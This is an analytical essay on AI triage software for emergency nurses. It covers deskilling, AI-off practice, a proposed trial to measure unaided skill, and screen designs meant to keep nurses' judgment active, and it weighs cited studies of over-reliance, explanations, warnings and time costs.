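
Some nurses believe deskilling is already happening. In *Risky Business*, National Nurses United accuses hospitals of using new technology to cut staff and to deskill and degrade nurses' work. The union's examples include automated handovers, which replace a conversation between two nurses about a patient. The Massachusetts Nurses Association has also criticized hospitals over AI and surveyed nurses (Hoodline, 2026).

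Nurses who use these tools every day may notice a change before researchers do, but their unions are bargaining over staffing and have reasons to emphasize the harm. To support a claim that software deskills triage nurses, a union or hospital would have to compare nurses' unaided triage before and after the software arrived, preferably with a control group of nurses elsewhere who never had it. An opinion survey can't provide that evidence. UMass Memorial reported that triage accuracy improved after it introduced KATE, but the nurses had KATE's help, so the result doesn't measure their unaided skill.

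Nurses' ratings of their own skill would be a poor substitute for a test, because a department that relied on them could easily miss a decline. In *Triage knowledge and skills among nurses in emergency units*, a study at a hospital in Hawassa, Ethiopia, 76.2 percent of nurses rated their triage skill as good, while 51.5 percent had low scores for triage knowledge. The two figures are not directly comparable, since knowledge and skill are different things.

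### What a loss would cost

A loss of triage skill could do more harm on ordinary days, when nurses need that skill to catch the software's mistakes, than during outages, which are rare. Outages are still the most obvious danger. If the network fails, nurses have to triage without the software, probably in a department already struggling because its other systems are down too.

Under almost any realistic assumptions, a decline in nurses' unaided skill would cause more triage errors on ordinary days than during software outages, because outages affect so few patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that a department sees 60,000 patients a year and its software is down for two days, when about 330 patients arrive. If the nurses' unaided accuracy has fallen from 80 to 70 percent, about 33 more of those patients get the wrong triage level. Suppose also that the software is wrong for 15 percent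 of patients during the year, or about 9,000 people, and that the nurses now correct 30 percent of those errors instead of 40 percent. About 900 more patients then get the wrong level.

Unusual patients would probably suffer most. Models are trained on few examples of rare conditions, so they are more likely to be wrong about them, and the nurse's own judgment matters more. Greengrass argues that never-skilling may be concentrated in ambiguous cases, because clinicians get the most help with those. A new nurse could become good at triaging sprained wrists, which she would have learned anyway, but never learn to recognize a leaking artery.

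Some loss of skill would be harmless. A nurse who can no longer recite the modifiers for abdominal pain is worse off only when the program is down, and she could then read them from a printed card. If the program saves her a minute and she spends it looking at the patient, her triage may improve, but in a crowded department she may have to spend that minute on the next patient.

### Keeping the skill

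Van de Sande and colleagues propose AI-off practice, periods of ordinary work or simulation with the AI disabled. They also recommend that hospitals separately measure performance with and without AI. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest regular AI-off sessions for trainees.

In triage, a hospital could hide the recommended level for one shift a month so that nurses practice without it, though any extra errors would affect the patients who come that day. Suppose a nurse gets 84 percent of levels right with the software and 80 percent without it, and sees 40 patients a shift. Each shift without the software then adds between one and two wrong levels, or about 19 a year. If she works 138 other shifts a year, the monthly practice has to prevent about one wrong level for every 290 patients on those shifts to offset the added errors. That seems achievable, but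 nobody has shown that one shift a month would be enough.

The Polish study is a reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI would preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection fell anyway. Either the AI did not cause the decline, or working without it was not enough to prevent one, perhaps because people learn little from practice if they never find out what they missed.

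Case review could provide that feedback. Each month, a nurse might review ten of her own cases, with the triage level she gave, the level the software recommended and the outcome. The cases should include some in which she accepted the recommendation. Before she sees each outcome, she should write down what she would do with the information available at triage. Otherwise, if a patient deteriorated without warning, her original decision will look like an obvious mistake. The specially trained nurses in Merano, who did better than the Manchester system, had daily audits, though the study can't show how much the audits contributed.

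Simulation lets nurses practice, without risk to patients, on cases they might otherwise see once in ten years. According to *Strategies to Enhance Knowledge and Practical Skills of Triage amongst Nurses*, simulation, thinking aloud and reflection can all help nurses develop triage decision-making. Written cases are cheap but poor practice for recognizing illness at a glance, because the writer has already picked out signs, such as sweating, that the nurse would need to notice. Actors or video would be better. A department with little money might do best to combine a few shifts without AI with case review, and save simulation for rare emergencies and new staff.

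New nurses need a different arrangement, since they have no skill to maintain yet. They could triage under supervision without seeing the software's recommended level until they reach a set standard. Alternatively, they could record their own level before seeing the software's, which gives them practice without depriving patients of its help.

### Measuring AI-off performance at triage

A study could test whether any of this is necessary. Researchers would need about a dozen emergency departments that plan to buy the same triage software, and would randomly assign half to install it now and half to wait a year. The waiting departments would show how much triage changes for other reasons, such as a new version of the scale or a bad winter. The Polish study had no such comparison group.

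Every nurse would take a test without the software's help before it is introduced, and again three, six and twelve months later. Each test would consist of 30 short videos of patients with their vital signs, and nurses would get a patient's history only if they asked for it. About ten of the patients would have a dangerous condition, and several would look ill despite normal vital signs. The videos would test all three abilities, whereas a written case mainly tests how nurses weigh signs. Beforehand, a panel that doesn't know the software's recommendations would agree on the right triage level for each patient. The researchers would need several equally difficult sets of videos so that nurses could not answer from memory.

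A study that tested 100 nurses with the software and 100 in departments still waiting for it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy. This assumes that nurses in the waiting departments get 75 percent of triage levels right and that lasting differences between nurses account for 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Differences between departments would reduce the study's precision, though comparing nurses with their own first test would improve it. Under-triage of the dangerous cases would need a separate analysis, and a study of this size could detect only a larger change in it.

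Nurses may concentrate harder on a test than at work, so the videos may not reveal a lapse in attention. To check for one, the departments with software could switch it off for five consecutive shifts after six months, while a second nurse independently triages a sample of the same patients in person. If agreement between the two nurses is low on the first shift and recovers by the fifth, attention is the likely problem. If it stays low, and the nurses' test results have also fallen since the start, they have probably lost skill. An emergency physician should be able to restore the software at any time, and the hospital should choose shifts with enough staff to work safely without it.

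The study should follow newly hired nurses separately, because they have no earlier skill to lose. Those who learn triage in departments with the software could take the same tests as those in departments still waiting for it. A year may be too short to see the full difference, but a gap that widened with each test would be a strong sign of never-skilling.

As with override logs, the researchers would have to withhold individual results from the nurses' managers, because a nurse who fears for her job might refuse the test or study for it. Each nurse could get her own results and an offer of extra training, while the hospital would see only the average for each department.

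## Interface designs that keep clinical judgment active

Nurses who enter their own triage level before seeing the software's get practice making the judgment themselves, but this order may also change how often they follow its wrong recommendations and reject its right ones. Researchers have tested several screen designs with physicians, students and online volunteers, but none of these experiments involved triage nurses, so the results apply to triage only by analogy.

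### One patient on four screens

The 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain could present in two ways. In both, her heart rate is 108 and she belongs at level 2. In the first, she has gray skin, which the software can't detect, so it recommends level 3. In the second, she looks fairly well, and a nurse working alone would choose level 3. But her record lists atrial fibrillation, which can send a clot to the arteries of the gut, and the software recommends level 2.

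On a pre-filled screen, much as in eCTAS, the software has already entered a triage level, so the nurse only has to decide whether to object. If she is busy, she can accept level 3 for the gray woman with one click, just as she can accept the correct level 2 for the woman with atrial fibrillation.

A side-by-side screen shows the AI's score next to an empty field where the nurse must enter a triage level herself. She has to read the score to accept it, but she can simply copy it. She also sees the score before she has formed her own judgment of the patient, so it can still anchor her decision.

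On a nurse-first screen, the nurse records a triage level before the software's score appears, then keeps or changes it. She has to weigh the patient's gray skin and heart rate herself, so she is more likely to choose level 2. For the other patient, she records a 3, sees the software's 2, and has to decide whether she missed something. She may defend her first answer instead, as the dermatologists usually did when they were wrong and the AI was right.

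A disagreement-only screen also asks the nurse to enter a triage level first, but shows the software's level only if the two differ. For most patients, she sees nothing more. KATE comes closest to this design. If a tired nurse gives the gray woman a 3 and the software also gives her a 3, no message appears.

Without any software, the nurse chooses a triage level and submits it, which counts as two steps. The step counts in the table use the same method and exclude any written reason.

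| Screen | What the nurse must think about | Steps | Errors it can catch | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | Whether to object to the score | 1 to accept, 2 to change | The nurse's | Accepting a wrong score without checking |
| Side-by-side | Which level to enter, with the score in view | 2 | The nurse's, and the software's if she resists the anchor | Copying a wrong score or drifting toward it |
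| Nurse-first | The patient, then any difference from the score | 3 | Both, if she is willing to change her mind | Defending a wrong first level |
| Disagreement-only | The patient, then the score if it differs | 2, or 3 after a disagreement | Both, if she is willing to change her mind | Defending a wrong first level, or taking silence for approval |

Nurse-first and disagreement-only screens give the nurse almost the same information. Once she has chosen a level, a matching score gives her no reason to change it, and seeing the match could make her too confident. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists wrongly treated their own information and an AI's predictions as independent. A triage score depends on what the nurse entered, so a match should reassure her only a little.

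### Answering before seeing the advice

Nurse-first screens are an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. Medicine has long used other forms, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI screens. They asked 199 online volunteers to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group worked alone, and the others had help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

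The researchers tested three forcing designs. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, as they would on a side-by-side screen.

Participants using the forcing designs over-relied on the AI significantly less than those who saw its suggestion immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

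The main comparison combines the three forcing designs, so it is better evidence for forcing in general than for answering first. The volunteers' dislike could also matter more in a hospital, because they used the screen for one session, while a triage nurse might use it 40 times a shift. She could enter a 3 for every patient just to reveal the AI's score, which would turn a nurse-first screen into a side-by-side one. A hospital that chose its screen based on nurses' preferences might pick the one that protects patients least.

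#### AI as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Each of the 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and kept or revised their answers.

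Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent on average, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 percent. Chance could explain this difference, since the margin of error runs from 1.7 points in favor of answering first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the AI first. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that chance is less likely to explain.

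The physicians' trial and the study by Buçinca and colleagues tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the physicians' trial, the AI alone scored 87 percent and physicians without it scored 75 percent, so moving toward its advice would usually have helped. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order better protects physicians when the AI is wrong.

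The 75 percent also comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second. Some of that group's improvement could be due to looking at the case again, because nobody revised their answers without AI. After participants saw the AI's analysis, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) also found that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. Clinicians with AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 37.2 percent for those without it. The AI alone did so in 77.1 percent, so clinicians missed much of the possible benefit. Agarwal and colleagues similarly report that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average gained nothing from them.

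*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which people did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they used a sequential hand-off. A hand-off differs from having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output, but the result is another reason not to assume that separating the two judgments always helps.

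A nurse-first screen therefore makes most sense where the software makes errors that nurses can catch. If the software is nearly always right and nurses seldom have information it lacks, the screen could do more harm by encouraging them to defend their own mistakes.

#### When the AI follows the clinician

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. They examined 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had been given the physician's answers, and in 3 percent when it had not.

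When a nurse enters her triage level before seeing a language model's, the model could repeat her opinion and she could mistake it for an independent one. The software should therefore compute its level without access to hers. Even then, a comment in her note such as "looks well, probably gastritis" could influence the model.

### Explanations and the errors they miss

Worded explanations like TriageGO's are meant to help nurses reject recommendations that rest on poor reasons. But Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations with a biased model and found that they did not protect clinicians from its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

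Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely analyze each explanation, because doing so takes effort. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked where 19 intensive care physicians looked while treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses, some of which were unsafe, and could change their own. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the factors that had mattered most and similar past cases.

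The physicians' eyes fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. The physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

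Participants still rated the explanations as useful, with an average score of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings for each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A hospital therefore can't learn whether nurses use explanations by asking whether they find them useful.

Triage nurses might notice less than these physicians did. A specialist can recognize a dangerous dose from the number alone, but a triage level of 3 for a woman with abdominal pain looks ordinary. The physicians also spent more than five minutes on each scenario and had already chosen their own dose.

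*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 75 online volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with an AI's verdict on the screen. For half of the pairs, the screen also showed the AI's similarity rating for the two faces, as a percentage. The percentage made people more accurate when the AI's verdict was right, but not when it was wrong.

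#### What a triage explanation can add

For the woman with gray skin, TriageGO might list her age, heart rate and normal blood pressure as the reasons for its level 3 recommendation. The nurse would find nothing to reject in this explanation because all of it would be true, but it would leave out her skin color, which the model never received.

For the other woman, the explanation might include atrial fibrillation, which the nurse didn't know about and can now ask about. An explanation can also reveal a typing error, such as a heart rate of 108 entered as 80. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not. A fact from the record might therefore be more useful to a nurse than the level the software derived from it.

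Language models can write much longer explanations, but Greengrass points out that these may not describe how the model reached its answer. Someone has to check the explanation as well as the answer. At triage, a short list of facts that the nurse can compare with the patient would be safer than a persuasive paragraph.

### Showing uncertainty, missing data and error rates

A recommended level can hide how close the decision was. Suppose the software recommends level 2 when a patient's chance of needing critical care reaches 5 percent. A patient with a 4.9 percent chance and another with a 0.5 percent chance could both get level 3. If the screen showed "level 3, close to level 2" for the first patient, the nurse would know that even a minor additional sign could justify level 2.

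Showing uncertainty is probably not enough by itself. In the meal experiment, one comparison group saw the AI's confidence level whenever its confidence was low, and the researchers counted that display among the simple designs that forcing improved on. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, reported that uncertain AI recommendations harmed radiologists' performance. He proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see AI advice only when they are unsure.

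That last rule would be risky at triage. A nurse who felt sure that the woman with atrial fibrillation was a level 3 would never see the software's rating of level 2. It seems safer for the software to withhold a level when its confidence is very low, and to show clearly that it has done so.

Missing data is a separate problem. If the woman usually goes to another hospital, her record here may list no illnesses, and the software could treat her as healthier than she is. Greengrass warns that a confidence display can falsely reassure clinicians if it doesn't reflect such gaps. Messages such as "no earlier records found" or "temperature not entered" would show the nurse what to ask or measure, and may be more informative than a percentage.

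#### Warning nurses about errors

A warning is the cheapest way to try to meet the awareness requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 175 university students judged whether each of 60 invented tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each sample and was wrong about all ten samples of one type.

Students told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those ten samples, compared with 20 percent for students told that the AI was 80 percent correct and 13 percent for those told that it was 20 percent wrong. Emphasizing the errors seems to work better, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Only the students told about the 20 percent error rate did significantly better than those told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

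Two further experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors among 198 online participants, but in the next experiment, with 243 participants, it made little difference while the AI was on.

| Mistakes on the samples that the AI got wrong | AI on | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI help, with warning | 32% | 15% |
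| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy, yet people who had read the warning made about eight times as many mistakes with the AI as people who never had its help. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer did significantly worse than the group that had worked alone, but the unwarned group still did. A warning might therefore reduce mis-skilling, even if it does little to stop clinicians from following the software's errors while they are using it.

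Kokje and colleagues found no clear benefit from stating an AI's accuracy rate. In an earlier experiment with 94 students, they described the same AI as 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy. The description did not significantly affect how well participants handled the AI's mistakes, although only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice.

A nurse who knows only the software's overall error rate has reason to doubt every score a little but can't tell which ones to check. A hospital could give her error rates for particular kinds of patients, such as "This software underrates about one in six patients over 65 with abdominal pain." It would need enough local data to calculate each rate, and nobody has tested whether nurses would act on this information.

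### A language model that flags disagreements

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, propose a tool that would fit a disagreement-only screen. For each patient, it retrieves the relevant parts of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 past visits, then uses DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to recommend a triage level with a written explanation. They suggest running it alongside the nurse to flag high-risk patients and cases where the nurse's level differs from the tool's.

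The researchers tested the system on 236 old cases from one hospital. In 80 percent of them, it chose the triage level that senior nurses had agreed on. Of 130 patients whose later course showed they had been seriously ill, the system identified 124 and the original triage nurses identified 117. But no nurse saw the system's flags, so the study can't show how many of those extra patients nurses would have moved to a more urgent level.

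It also suggests that a hospital would have to choose carefully which disagreements to show. If the system flagged every difference, even a nurse who always agreed with the experts would get a flag for one patient in five, and all of those flags would be wrong. Combining the levels into three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5) would reduce this only to 14 percent of patients. In 30 of those 33 cases, the system rated the patient too urgent. Nurses who saw many such flags might start to ignore them, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done with false alerts.

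Other flags could be wrong because the system, like the senior nurses who judged the cases, works only from written notes.

Timing could be another problem because the system takes about a minute per case, and by then the patient may be in the waiting room and the nurse busy with someone else. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that advice clinicians take seriously in an experiment may be unnecessary in practice if it arrives after they have acted. The software could start working as soon as the nurse enters the complaint and vital signs, and send any late flag to the nurse who watches the waiting room.

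A hospital might want flags only when the software rates a patient as more urgent than the nurse does. That would be safer and produce fewer flags, but it would give up much of the benefit the American departments may have gained from TriageGO, with which they assigned many more patients to levels 4 and 5. One compromise is to interrupt the nurse for possible under-triage and show possible over-triage without an interruption.

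### Is there time for this?

The main objection to all of these designs is that triage nurses don't have time for them. If a nurse spends longer thinking about one patient, the others wait longer to be assigned a triage level, and one of them may be having a stroke.

In a department with 200 arrivals a day, an extra 15 seconds per patient adds 50 minutes of nursing time. If only the 10 percent of patients on whom the nurse and the AI disagree need the extra time, it adds 5 minutes. Any added time lengthens the queue when a nurse is already at capacity, as she would be in a busy period if 15 patients arrived each hour and she took four minutes with each.

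| | 15 more seconds for every patient | 15 more seconds for 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients affected per day | 200 | 20 |
| Added nursing time per day | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Growth of the queue over four busy hours | 3 to 4 people | Less than 1 person |

The guess of fifteen seconds may be about right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI took 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw it first, or 92 seconds longer excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions. That is 9 to 15 percent of the AI-first group's 631 seconds. The same percentage increase would add 16 to 26 seconds to a three-minute triage. At 26 seconds each, the daily total would be 87 minutes across all patients, or 9 minutes across the 10 percent.

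The objection is therefore a good reason not to make nurses respond to a score for every patient, but a weak reason not to show them disagreements. It also rules out a compulsory 30-second wait, which would take 100 minutes a day. The software could create the same delay without adding time by withholding its score while the nurse takes the history.

The 10 percent is an assumption, and the Hong Kong results suggest it could be too low. At 20 percent, the added time would be 10 minutes a day, which still seems manageable in most departments.

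These figures exclude the time the nurse spends choosing her own level. She already spends that time when she works without software, so a disagreement-only screen adds no time when she and the software agree. A pre-filled screen could save that time. If a hospital bought the software to reduce the time nurses spend judging each patient, any design that keeps their judgment active will reduce the saving.

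### A specification for the override screen

The evidence favors a disagreement-only screen, though not strongly. The nurse records her level in an empty field while the software works out its own. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, she enters a 3 and the screen then shows something like this:

- Your level: 3. Software's level: 2.
- Main reasons: age 71, heart rate 108, atrial fibrillation in her record.
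- Missing: temperature. The software cannot assess her appearance.
- Keep 3, change to 2, or check the patient again.

The last option is there because a disagreement doesn't have to end in acceptance or rejection. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that even wrong advice can lead a clinician to order a test or arrange a follow-up. A triage nurse might ask one more question or repeat the heart rate. The woman should have the more urgent of the two levels until the nurse has done so.

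Nobody has tested this screen as a whole. "Tested elsewhere" in the table means researchers have tested the feature, or a similar one, outside triage.

| What the screen does | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skips all later steps if the nurse chooses level 1 | Inferred | These patients need treatment immediately |
| Hides the score until the nurse records a level | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance in online volunteers; order made no clear overall difference for physicians |
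| Computes the score without the nurse's level | Inferred | GPT-4 moved toward physicians' answers when it had seen them |
| Shows the score only for disagreements that would change the patient's care | Inferred | Wong and Wong propose flags but have not tried them with nurses |
| Shows "no score available" if the software fails, and no sign of approval if the levels match | Inferred | A nurse could otherwise mistake a failure for agreement |
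| Lists a few facts, any missing data and what the software cannot assess | Inferred | Explanations have not reliably protected people from wrong advice, but new facts may help |
| Gives the software's error rate for similar patients | General warnings tested elsewhere, with mixed results; specific rates inferred | Warnings reduced errors in some experiments but not in others |
| Makes keeping and changing a level equally quick | Inferred | Extra steps can discourage correct overrides |
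| Asks for a reason first only when the nurse moves a patient out of level 1 or 2 | Inferred | The threshold model for override costs |
| Stores the nurse's first level, the score and her final level | Inferred | A hospital cannot measure deference without all three |

The screen should not ask "Are you sure?" when the nurse keeps her own triage level, since that would make overriding the AI harder. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report in *SimClinician* that a confirmation step raised acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23 percent, but their clinicians were computer simulations. The program changed some overrides to acceptances when they were scored as too weak to overcome the added friction, so the result is not evidence about people.

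A well-designed screen can't help if the nurse and the software both wrongly assign a gray-looking woman to triage level 3, because there is no disagreement to display. Greengrass cautions clinicians not to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Only the nurse's own skill can catch that error, which is a reason to combine the screen with regular practice without the AI.
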